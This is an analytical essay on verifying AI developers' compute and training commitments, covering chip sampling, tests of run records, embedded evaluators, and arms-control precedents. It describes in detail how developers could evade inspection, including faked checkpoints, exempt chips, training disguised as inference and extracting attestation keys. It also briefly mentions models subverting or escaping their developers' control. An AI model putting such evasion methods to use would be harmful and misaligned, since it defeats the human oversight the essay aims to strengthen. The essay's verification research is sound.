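*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how quickly the number of models above a fixed compute threshold will grow. It assumes that the compute used for AI will grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and that 40% of it will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the following two years. It divides this training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023.

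| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast only approximates the number of models each law will cover. It could be too high because some models above 10^25 FLOP will never go on sale in Europe, and some that generate only images or video may not count as general-purpose. It could also be too low because Epoch's database lists only notable models and its totals leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts.

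The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months, which fits the forecast well. Compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI is also growing at close to the rate Kumar and Manning assumed for AI as a whole.

The forecast for 10^26 FLOP looks more doubtful. Kaplan's statement implies that one of the best-funded developers released most of its 2026 models without reaching that level. The 40% share for training released models may also be too high. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up less than 36% of OpenAI's spending in 2024. If developers keep moving compute into experiments and internal AI agents, fewer models will cross the threshold than total compute would suggest. It is hard to say how far off the forecast is, because almost none of the past year's leading models has even an outside compute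 estimate.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. It would cover a fairly stable number of models, with a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. Regulators would not have to keep revising it, but they would need to know the size of the largest run in the world, which no developer now has to publish.

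## Run records and independent inspection

Even if the law required developers to report their largest training run, the regulator would receive only a declaration, and any supporting calculations would come from the same company. To verify the run's total compute, an inspector needs records that the developer couldn't alter afterwards. Researchers have designed ways to collect such records from the chips, and developers have begun to let outside evaluators into their offices.

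### Sampling chips for traces of a run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme in which an inspector examines a small number of chips to find out whether any large run broke the rules. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme is meant for a developer that will cheat only if it can still look honest. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. The developer stores this snapshot. The firmware records a hash of it, a short code that would be different if anyone altered the snapshot and that nobody can turn back into weights.
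2. The developer keeps a record of every run, including the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved along the way.
3. The inspector picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads their hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer produces the matching snapshot and the record of the run it came from. The inspector tests whether that run would have produced the snapshot, then checks the run's size and data against the rules.

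Developers split a large model's weights across many chips, so each snapshot contains only a fragment of the model. A fragment is still enough to identify the run, because it contains at least millions of values, and a run with different data or settings would almost certainly produce different ones. The snapshots must be taken at random times, since a developer that knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each one. The chips also need physical inspection, because someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its software protections but will usually leave visible damage.

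One incriminating snapshot is enough to prove a breach. If a share *q* of the chips have one, and the inspector wants to find at least one with probability *p*, the number of chips to sample is:

sample ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

Suppose a developer with a million H100s secretly trains a model with 4×10^26 FLOP, twice promise A's limit. Snapshots from the first half of the run can't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped at the limit. The second half takes another 2×10^26 FLOP. At full speed an H100 performs 8.64×10^19 FLOP a day, so it would occupy about 77,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.7% of the fleet. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the rate Shavit uses, 95% of those chips would take at least one during those 30 days. That makes *q* about 7.3%, and the inspector needs to sample 31 chips to have a 90% chance of catching the run.

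Real chips run below peak speed, so the same work occupies more of them and is easier to detect. At 40% utilisation it would occupy 193,000 chips, and 12 samples would be enough. Small breaches are harder to detect. If the developer stopped at 2.2×10^26 FLOP, the 77,000 chips would have worked past the limit for only three days, and about a quarter of them would have taken a snapshot in that time. The 31 samples would then have a 47% chance of finding the breach, and raising that to 90% would take 114 samples.

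These numbers are very small for a fleet of a million chips. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors would be enough even for a much harder task, finding any run of about 10^25 FLOP among ten million fast chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The conditions behind this arithmetic are hard to meet. Inspectors need a complete list of the developer's chips, and chipmakers have to build the snapshot firmware and stop owners from replacing it. Shavit noted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features, and the world's stock is far larger now. The firmware also can't easily tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. If a tenth of the million chips were exempt, those 100,000 chips could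 reach promise A's limit in about two months without taking any snapshots.

### Testing whether a record is genuine

A developer might submit a fabricated record. Repeating the whole run to check it would take as much compute as the original, and even an honestly reported run never produces exactly the same weights twice, because of small variations in the hardware. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for tests that need less compute and tried them on small language models, namely GPT-2-Small and members of the Pythia family.

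An inspector can repeat part of the run by training from one checkpoint on the data that the record lists next and comparing the result with the following checkpoint. If a run has 1,000 segments between checkpoints and the developer has falsified 100 of them, repeating 22 at random gives a 90% chance of including a falsified one and takes 2.2% of the training compute. If only ten are falsified, the inspector has to repeat about 206 segments, or a fifth of the run, for the same chance.

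Choi and colleagues found a much cheaper test that works on every segment. Shortly after training on a text, a model predicts it better than it predicts similar text it has never seen. They define:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the training text

In a genuine training record, the model's memorisation of each batch of data jumps at the first checkpoint after it trained on that batch, then fades. Checkpoints that the developer made up lack this jump. An inspector needs to test only a sample of the data to check for it. The effect was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion parameters than in one with 70 million.

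The jumps also give an upper bound on how much of the listed data a developer could have skipped. Suppose 10% of unseen texts have jumps below a certain size. If 4% of the texts listed for a segment also have jumps below that size, the developer skipped at most about 40% of that segment (4% divided by 10%).

A more ambitious way to cheat would be to construct a second, false run that does end in the finished weights. The developer could choose supposedly random starting weights that were already close to the finished ones, or design training data that pushed the weights towards them. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues have the developer commit in advance to a random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data.

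The tests caught every previously published attack on similar schemes and used as little as 1.3% of the original training compute. For a run at promise A's limit, that would be 2.6×10^24 FLOP, which is nearly as much as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining but would cost only about $3.6 million at the prices used earlier.

A developer breaking promise A would want to leave training out of the record. The memorisation test looks for the opposite, which is recorded data that the developer never used. Repeating a segment with omitted training would expose the omission, because the listed data would not account for the change in the weights. A developer could try to squeeze the hidden training into a few segments and hope the inspector repeated others. But the weights would then move unusually far in those segments, and Choi and colleagues also plot that distance for the whole run.

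Choi and colleagues offer no proof that their tests would defeat a new attack, and they expect small falsifications to get through. Their experiments covered models thousands of times smaller than current ones, trained on fixed collections of text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training material during training, so a record would also have to include its attempts. The inspector also needs to see the weights and data, and Choi and colleagues left how to keep them secret to later work.

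*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a more recent prototype, a platform that runs training jobs submitted by engineers and signs hashes of the data, settings and finished model. Anyone who receives the signed record can check whether it has been changed. The prototype handles only simple models that classify images or make predictions from tables, and it would not stop a developer from training a forbidden model on other machines.

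### Looking for undeclared work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and co-authors, treats detecting undeclared work and checking declared runs as separate problems. Inspectors would have to account for all the computing in known data centres and establish that there are no hidden ones, which they could look for using satellite images and purchase records. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a developer who evaded one might still be caught by another. The last column of the table below gives a rough judgement, based on recent work, of how ready each layer is.

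| Layer | What it would provide | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A signed statement of what each chip ran | On sale, but open to physical attack |
| Devices on network connections | A trace of the data that chips send and receive | Research |
| Sensors for power and similar signals | Signs of what kind of job a chip is doing | Research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a hidden run | Usable now |
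| Interviews | Answers that inspectors can compare with records | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Evidence the developer did not choose to give | Usable by governments, not rival companies |

The chip features include confidential computing, in which a chip runs a job in a protected area and signs a statement of which code it ran. An inspector can check the signature without seeing the weights or data, a protection that Choi and colleagues' tests don't provide. However, the technology mainly protects customers from one another and from remote attackers, whereas an inspector has to guard against cheating by the chip's owner. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract the secret keys used to sign such statements. Inspectors would therefore still have to combine signed statements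 with physical inspection.

External devices avoid relying on the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way for a cluster's operator to fingerprint all data entering and leaving the cluster to prove that it ran nothing undeclared. The method doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, which would be valuable between rivals who suspect each other's hardware. But it doesn't show whether the declared jobs comply, so an inspector would still need run records.

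Electrical measurements can show what kind of work a chip is doing, because training tends to draw power in a regular rhythm as chips calculate together and then exchange results. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 during training, inference and non-AI work, including some episodes where training was hidden in work declared as inference. A developer might hide a run in the same way to break promise C. The experiment used one instrumented chip, and monitoring a data centre whose owner is trying to disguise the signal would be much harder.

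Inspectors also need to know where the chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses timing how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers at known locations. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. The technique is intended for enforcing export controls but could later support agreements on AI.

Most published plans still depend on in-person inspection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and seven of them include on-site inspectors. Four include cryptographic proof of training, and only three include rerunning declared jobs.

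### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have been quicker to admit outside reviewers than to install verification devices. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company gave it existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies also provided their most capable internal models, then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Both reviews depended heavily on what the companies chose to provide.

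Employee-like access should let evaluators look for evidence themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have equipment and workspace at Anthropic and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings but can't veto METR's reports.

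On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors, whose terms are narrower:

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Terms on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date | Checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records | OpenAI's general rules on publication and disclosure periods |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records | Two public reports, with possible redactions |
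| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Possible redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Transluce is taking no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will report which requests for more access OpenAI refused, and will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

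Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but concludes that it doesn't meet that promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

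Nothing in the table covers how much compute a run used. METR's assessment comes closest. With the model's size and a full count of the tokens in its attempts, METR could estimate how many operations that run used. To check promise A, METR would also need the compute used in the pretraining behind the run and a list of all the other runs. Without these, it would have to take OpenAI's word that this run was the largest.

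Outside evaluators may find it easier to see compute records at Anthropic. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators deep access to its information instead. This suggests that METR's staff could see compute logs there, but the offer is not a commitment to have the logs audited.

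METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much redaction can remove. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

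Redaction would weaken a report on promise A less than one on how fast AI is speeding up research, where readers need to weigh evidence that can be interpreted in several ways. A rival checking promise A mainly needs to know whether any run exceeded 2×10^26 FLOP, and an evaluator could answer that without disclosing any model's size. The rival would have to trust the evaluator's work, but would not need to see the evidence that Anthropic wants to hide.

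The rules on talking to staff could do more harm. Suppose an OpenAI engineer knows of an undeclared run and approaches someone from Apollo. If OpenAI hasn't pre-approved the engineer to talk to Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that even after an approved conversation, it can't publish what it learned unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which may be a useful warning. But these rules weaken interviews and whistleblowing, two of the few layers that are ready to use.

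Delayed publication is another concern. OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before they are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security flaw, because early publication would help attackers. But after a breach of promise A, even a month's delay would give the cluster of 200,000 H100s mentioned earlier enough time to train another model up to the limit.

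*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be one. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks the standards for financial auditors would disqualify it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms of the arrangement, and METR has since published findings on the speed of Anthropic's research that NPR says worried people in the field. Publishing them is some evidence of METR's independence, but it doesn't prevent Anthropic from ending METR's access.

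### Whether there is anything definite to verify

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Cotra recommends that evaluators focus on producing evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other developers could then copy methods that work, scientists outside the industry could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators are.

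Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published five days later, takes nearly the opposite approach and proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Apollo is following this approach at OpenAI, where one claim it will test is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. The claim is clear enough to guide an investigation, but reasonable experts could disagree about how much evidence would establish it.

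Cotra's objection is persuasive for claims like that one, but weaker for limits on compute. Whether a run exceeded 2×10^26 FLOP has a definite answer once the parties agree on what to count. They haven't agreed yet, and no developer has promised to stay below such a limit, so an evaluator has nothing to verify today. But the parties could negotiate definitions without first solving the scientific problem of measuring risk. Cotra's case for publishing evidence is also harder to apply here, because compute and training details are what developers most want to keep from each other.

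### A minimum run record

To settle promises A and C, a record needs to show how large each run was, when it began and whether the list is complete. The following entries would be enough, assuming the parties have agreed on a counting rule:

| Entry | Promise | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number, type and location of every chip | A and C | Lets inspectors look for chips doing undeclared work |
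| Start date of each run and the weights it started from | A and C | Links continued runs and identifies new pretraining |
| Model size, tokens processed and generated, and number format | A | Gives the count from the model |
| Chip-hours and activity logs from outside the training program | A | Gives a separate count from the hardware |
| Random seed, and hashes of code, data and regular checkpoints | A and C | Lets inspectors test the record later |

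Developers run huge numbers of small experiments, so the parties would need a minimum size for recording. They could, for example, record any model once the compute behind its weights reaches 2×10^24 FLOP, 1% of promise A's limit. The total would be cumulative, as in the EU, so developers could not keep a large run off the list by splitting it up. A million H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 4.8×10^26 FLOP in two weeks, enough for at most about 240 new models of that size, so the list would stay manageable. A serious pretraining run would soon appear on it, because a hundred thousand of those chips would reach the minimum in 14 hours.

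If an evaluator receives the hash of a checkpoint on 10 January, this proves that the checkpoint existed by then, but not when the run began. A developer breaking promise C could therefore hide an early start by sending the first hash weeks late. The parties can prevent this by having the evaluator issue the random seed only after the ban ends, since a run that used that seed could not have begun earlier. Choi and colleagues' tests could check that the run used the seed, and inspectors would still have to check the chips for runs missing from the record.

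In response to Anthropic's six-week delay, readers questioned whether the company had ever planned to start sooner. No record of runs can answer that question, but an evaluator with employee-like access might find the answer in earlier planning documents. Developers could make this easier to check by giving an evaluator a dated hash of their training schedule before they announce a delay.

The developer could keep the most sensitive parts of the record (its weights, data and code) on its own machines, where an embedded evaluator would read them and rerun sampled segments of the training. Only the hashes need to leave immediately, and Shavit suggests that chips could send them directly to a server the inspector trusts. If the parties feared that a developer would destroy its checkpoints, an independent trust could hold encrypted copies. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a similar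 arrangement for proving which data a model was trained on, but warns that commercial concerns may make developers reluctant to reveal their training records.

Rivals would receive only a dated statement of whether the evaluator had found a breach, what it had been unable to check, and whether the developer had redacted anything important. METR is already working at Anthropic and has agreed to assessments at OpenAI, so it could apply the same counting rule to both companies. It would also learn valuable secrets about each, which is a strong reason to leave the weights and data where they are.

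## What theory and arms control history say about declared figures

When governments try to limit weapons, evidence that reassures a rival can also help it, and this problem has often prevented any agreement. An evaluator working at both Anthropic and OpenAI would face the same problem.

### Why inspection can prevent an agreement

States spend heavily on weapons even when a deal to build fewer would leave both sides better off. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could always let inspectors in. But inspectors learn more than whether the state is complying. A visit to check a base for banned missiles can also reveal how to attack the base.

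An agreement therefore has to meet a transparency requirement and a security requirement. Inspection must be close enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. In a simplified form of their model, a state has no reason to cheat if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds before the other side reacts, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is what the cheater loses when the agreement collapses, *G* is the gain from new weapons, and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 40, *k* is 1 and λ is 20%. To deter cheating, monitors then have to catch at least 62.5% of attempts that haven't yet succeeded. If λ rises to 25%, they have to catch 87%. A state that can safely accept only enough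 inspection to catch 70% could make a deal when λ is 20% but not when it is 25%. Inspections must go deeper when a cheater can gain a decisive advantage faster. This is discouraging for an industry where leads last a few months.

Iraq is the starkest of their examples. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A rival who treats every redaction in an evaluator's report as a sign of cheating could make the same mistake.

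The United States and the Soviet Union worked around this problem in the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. An evaluator's yes-or-no finding on promise A would serve the same purpose.

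### What compute figures give away

More detailed figures would let rivals do more of the checking themselves, but they would also learn more about the company:

| Disclosure | Promise it helps to check | What else a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that no run passed the limit | A | Very little |
| Exact compute of each model | A | Efficiency, by comparison with test scores |
| Model size and number of tokens | A | Running costs and parts of the training recipe |
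| Share of compute for each activity, every two weeks | B | When a large run begins and ends |
| Start date of each pretraining run | C | Roughly when the next model will be ready |

Suppose a company announces that it trained a model with 7×10^25 FLOP, and its rivals would have needed 3×10^26 to match it. The rivals learn that they are behind and that a fourfold improvement in efficiency is possible. That gives them a reason to look for the method, even though the company hasn't disclosed it.

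This can undo the benefit of better information. In the assurance game described at the start, a developer should slow down only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival is slowing too. If the rival's figures also help the developer overtake, the payoff for racing past a slowed rival might rise from 3 to 3.5, and the developer would then need to be more than 80% sure. Figures that raised its confidence from 60% to 75% would lead it to slow down under the old payoffs but not under the new ones.

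DeepSeek's disclosures in the winter of 2024–25 are a partial test. After DeepSeek released R1 and commentators focused on the low training cost of its base model, Altman welcomed the competition and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is weak evidence about disclosure alone, because the quality of R1 may have mattered more to OpenAI than the cost figure, but the race certainly did not become calmer in the short term.

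### When visible figures calm a race

Companies may also race because they wrongly believe a rival is ahead, and accurate figures could correct that belief. In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Fear of a "missile gap" faded, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Accurate figures can also alarm the side they show to be behind. Some historians think the exposure of Soviet weakness helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba in 1962.

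*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models AI development as a race in which each team can improve its chance of finishing first by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that sees a wide gap behind it has room to be careful, but one that sees a narrow gap has more reason to cut corners. The model doesn't include agreements to slow down, so it omits the main benefit that compute reports are supposed to bring.

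Which effect is larger depends on what rivals believe beforehand. Accurate figures should calm rivals who overestimate a company's lead and alarm those who underestimate it. The errors found so far in outside estimates don't suggest a calming effect. Kaplan says that outsiders overestimated the compute behind Claude models, so a rival who believed them was probably underestimating Anthropic's methods. The effect also depends on whether rivals can act on what they learn. A company that discovers it is behind has fewer ways to respond if every company is already under a cap that an evaluator checks.

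Evaluators inside several companies could look for more direct evidence by checking whether a company brought forward or postponed a training run after a rival published its figures, and whether staff cited those figures as the reason in internal documents. Until somebody does this, it is safer to publish only what is needed to judge whether a company kept its promise, and to leave finer details with the evaluator.

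### Standard displacement and the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was an early arms limit that depended on an invented unit. The United States and Britain could each eventually keep 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty measured all these tonnages in "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully crewed, armed and supplied for war but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Because fuel didn't count, a navy with long distances to cover could carry more of it without giving up guns or armour.

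Naval architects began to design ships around the Washington Naval Treaty's definitions. Britain put all nine main guns of HMS *Nelson* in front of the bridge, partly to save weight by shortening the area that needed heavy armour. The cruiser limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns became the standard that navies built to. The treaty did not count carriers of 10,000 tons or less, so Japan planned the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000. The London Naval Treaty ended that exemption in 1930. AI developers have the same incentive to train models with just under 10^26 FLOP, or to move work into categories that aren't counted.

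Some governments gave false figures. Japan declared its *Mogami*-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, but they displaced about 11,200, nearly a third more. Germany, which had accepted the 35,000-ton limit in later agreements with Britain, declared the *Bismarck* at that weight and built it at more than 41,000. The *Bismarck*'s excess would fall within the 30% margin that the European Commission allows for compute totals, and the *Mogami*'s would be just outside it.

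The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it worked for more than a decade because battleships took years to build, and spies and reporters could easily see them under construction. The British Admiralty knew that small excesses in tonnage would go unnoticed but thought that large ones would be detected. The same governments failed to agree on limits for aircraft, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes. Inspectors could have checked for this, but Britain feared that they would discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

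An AI data centre is more like an aircraft factory than a shipyard, because the same chips can serve customers one week and train a new model the next. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies the general problem of how states can limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. Unlike a ship or an aircraft, a finished model can be copied in minutes and trained further after release. A battleship's displacement was also a fairly stable guide to its strength, whereas the capability available from a given amount of compute may grow several times over in a year.

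### Counting soldiers in Vienna

In October 1973, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact began talks in Vienna on reducing their forces in central Europe. NATO wanted each side to cut its ground troops to 700,000. In 1976 the Pact declared that it had 805,000 there. NATO put the Pact's total at about 960,000 and its own at 791,000.

The size of the cuts depended heavily on which starting figure was used. To reach the common ceiling, NATO would have to withdraw 91,000 troops. The Pact would have to withdraw 105,000 by its own count, roughly the same as NATO, but about 260,000 by NATO's count. Some of the gap may have come from counting rules, such as whether to include uniformed men doing jobs that civilians did in the West. NATO could not be sure how much came from these rules and how much from false figures, and the Pact had little reason to admit to a larger army that it would then have to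 cut.

NATO stopped insisting on agreed troop totals in December 1985. It proposed small initial withdrawals of 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet soldiers, with 30 inspections a year to check the forces that remained. The talks still ended in February 1989 without a treaty. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces concentrated on tanks, artillery, aircraft and other equipment, which inspectors could count more easily than soldiers. The political climate had also changed greatly by then, so the switch to counting equipment doesn't fully explain why the parties reached agreement.

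The dispute is a reason to avoid promises that depend on a contested baseline. A promise to halve capabilities compute requires agreement on how much a company used before, and the company gains by exaggerating that figure. Promise A sets an absolute limit, so it needs no baseline. Promise B needs an agreed total for the same period but not a historical one.

A compute baseline would also go out of date much faster than a count of soldiers. If a company's computing power grows fourfold a year, a baseline that takes six months to negotiate will show only half the company's current computing power. But computers log their activity automatically, so the parties could recalculate a disputed total under several counting rules. The Vienna negotiators had no comparable log of the Pact's soldiers.

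### New START's declarations and spot checks

New START, in force between the United States and Russia from February 2011, combined detailed declarations with inspections. Each side could have no more than 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. They exchanged data on their forces every six months and notified each other of changes between exchanges, such as a missile moving to another base. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number.

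Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked a missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover as long as the number remained clear. This let the inspectors test the declaration without learning how the warheads were designed. Together the two countries carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

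The treaty's count was also partly a convention. A bomber counted as one warhead even if it could carry many more. The number was a poor measure of destructive power, but both sides applied the same rule and could check the result. Developers could similarly accept a crude compute count, as long as they could not easily evade the limit by using operations that the count left out.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* credits New START and earlier treaties with making the security environment more predictable. But New START's checks lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its part in the transparency process in 2023. The treaty's five-year extension, described in CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its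 Past*, ran out in February 2026. METR's access likewise depends on Anthropic, which can withdraw it.

New START's approach of declaring everything and inspecting a sample is the closest historical model for a register of training runs, but its six-monthly data exchanges would be far too infrequent. A missile stays in service for decades, so a count made in March is usually still about right in August. A developer with 200,000 H100s could start a run just after one exchange and reach promise A's limit about five months before the next.

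### Plan A and hidden projects

All these treaties left each side with secrets to protect. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Plan A*, which would remove many such secrets. The United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI under what the plan calls total research transparency. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains that anyone could see roughly what any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected.

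Cotra thinks this would make compliance almost trivial to verify, because researchers at competing companies could look for themselves and object at once. Outsiders would not have to guess in advance which information mattered, as METR had to when it sent companies questions for its risk report. But as Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict, companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Cotra thinks a more limited system based on outside auditors is more likely. According to Rodriguez and Cox's notes to a podcast about the plan, its authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%.

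Publishing research is dangerous if somebody can use it in secret, so Plan A also relies on monitoring chips. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. Monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. They expect that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects.

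Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train weakens this part of the plan. One reader, backslashN, calls this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to train dangerous models with published methods. Another reader, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that covert projects are easier than the plan assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

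Vladimir Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, and thinks that even matching Fable 5.2 would still take more than 10^26 FLOP. The gap between that figure and 1.5×10^27, Nesov's guess for Anthropic's delayed run, matters a great deal to a small project. The table assumes 40% utilisation and a world total equivalent to 20 million H100s:

| Hidden H100s | Share of world total | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 1.5×10^27 FLOP |
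|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 9.5 months | 12 years |
| 50,000 | 0.25% | 8 weeks | 2.4 years |
| 200,000 | 1% | 2 weeks | 7 months |

The last row is roughly everything outside the large data centres, and it would all be hard to gather in one place. A project with 10,000 chips is more plausible. It would need about 14 megawatts, a small amount compared with the largest AI sites, and in under a year it could train a model of the size Anthropic described.

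Nesov's reply therefore holds for now, but better methods would weaken it. If efficiency grew sixfold in a year and the new methods were public, the project with 10,000 chips could match the larger model in about two years instead of twelve. Published research would also save it most of the experiments that use so much of a frontier developer's compute. *AI 2040*, the plan's own scenario of how events might unfold, acknowledges this danger. In it, researchers find a promising way for models to keep learning on the job, a discovery that would be "a huge gift" to covert projects. Everyone would see the discovery before the world could debate it and perhaps ban its use.

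A covert project probably still could not keep pace. With 10,000 chips, it would have a two-thousandth of the world's computing power, and the open projects would have stronger models to defend themselves with. But a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to help with a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. Limits on compute protect better against a rival pulling ahead than against a small group building something dangerous, and that difference will grow as methods improve.

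### What rivals may lawfully tell each other

Competition law also limits what companies can agree to, a problem governments do not have. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn some kinds of agreement without hearing any justification, such as deals between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a coordinated pause as such a deal.

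Courts might not accept safety as a defence. In a 1978 antitrust case, a society of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the industry, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

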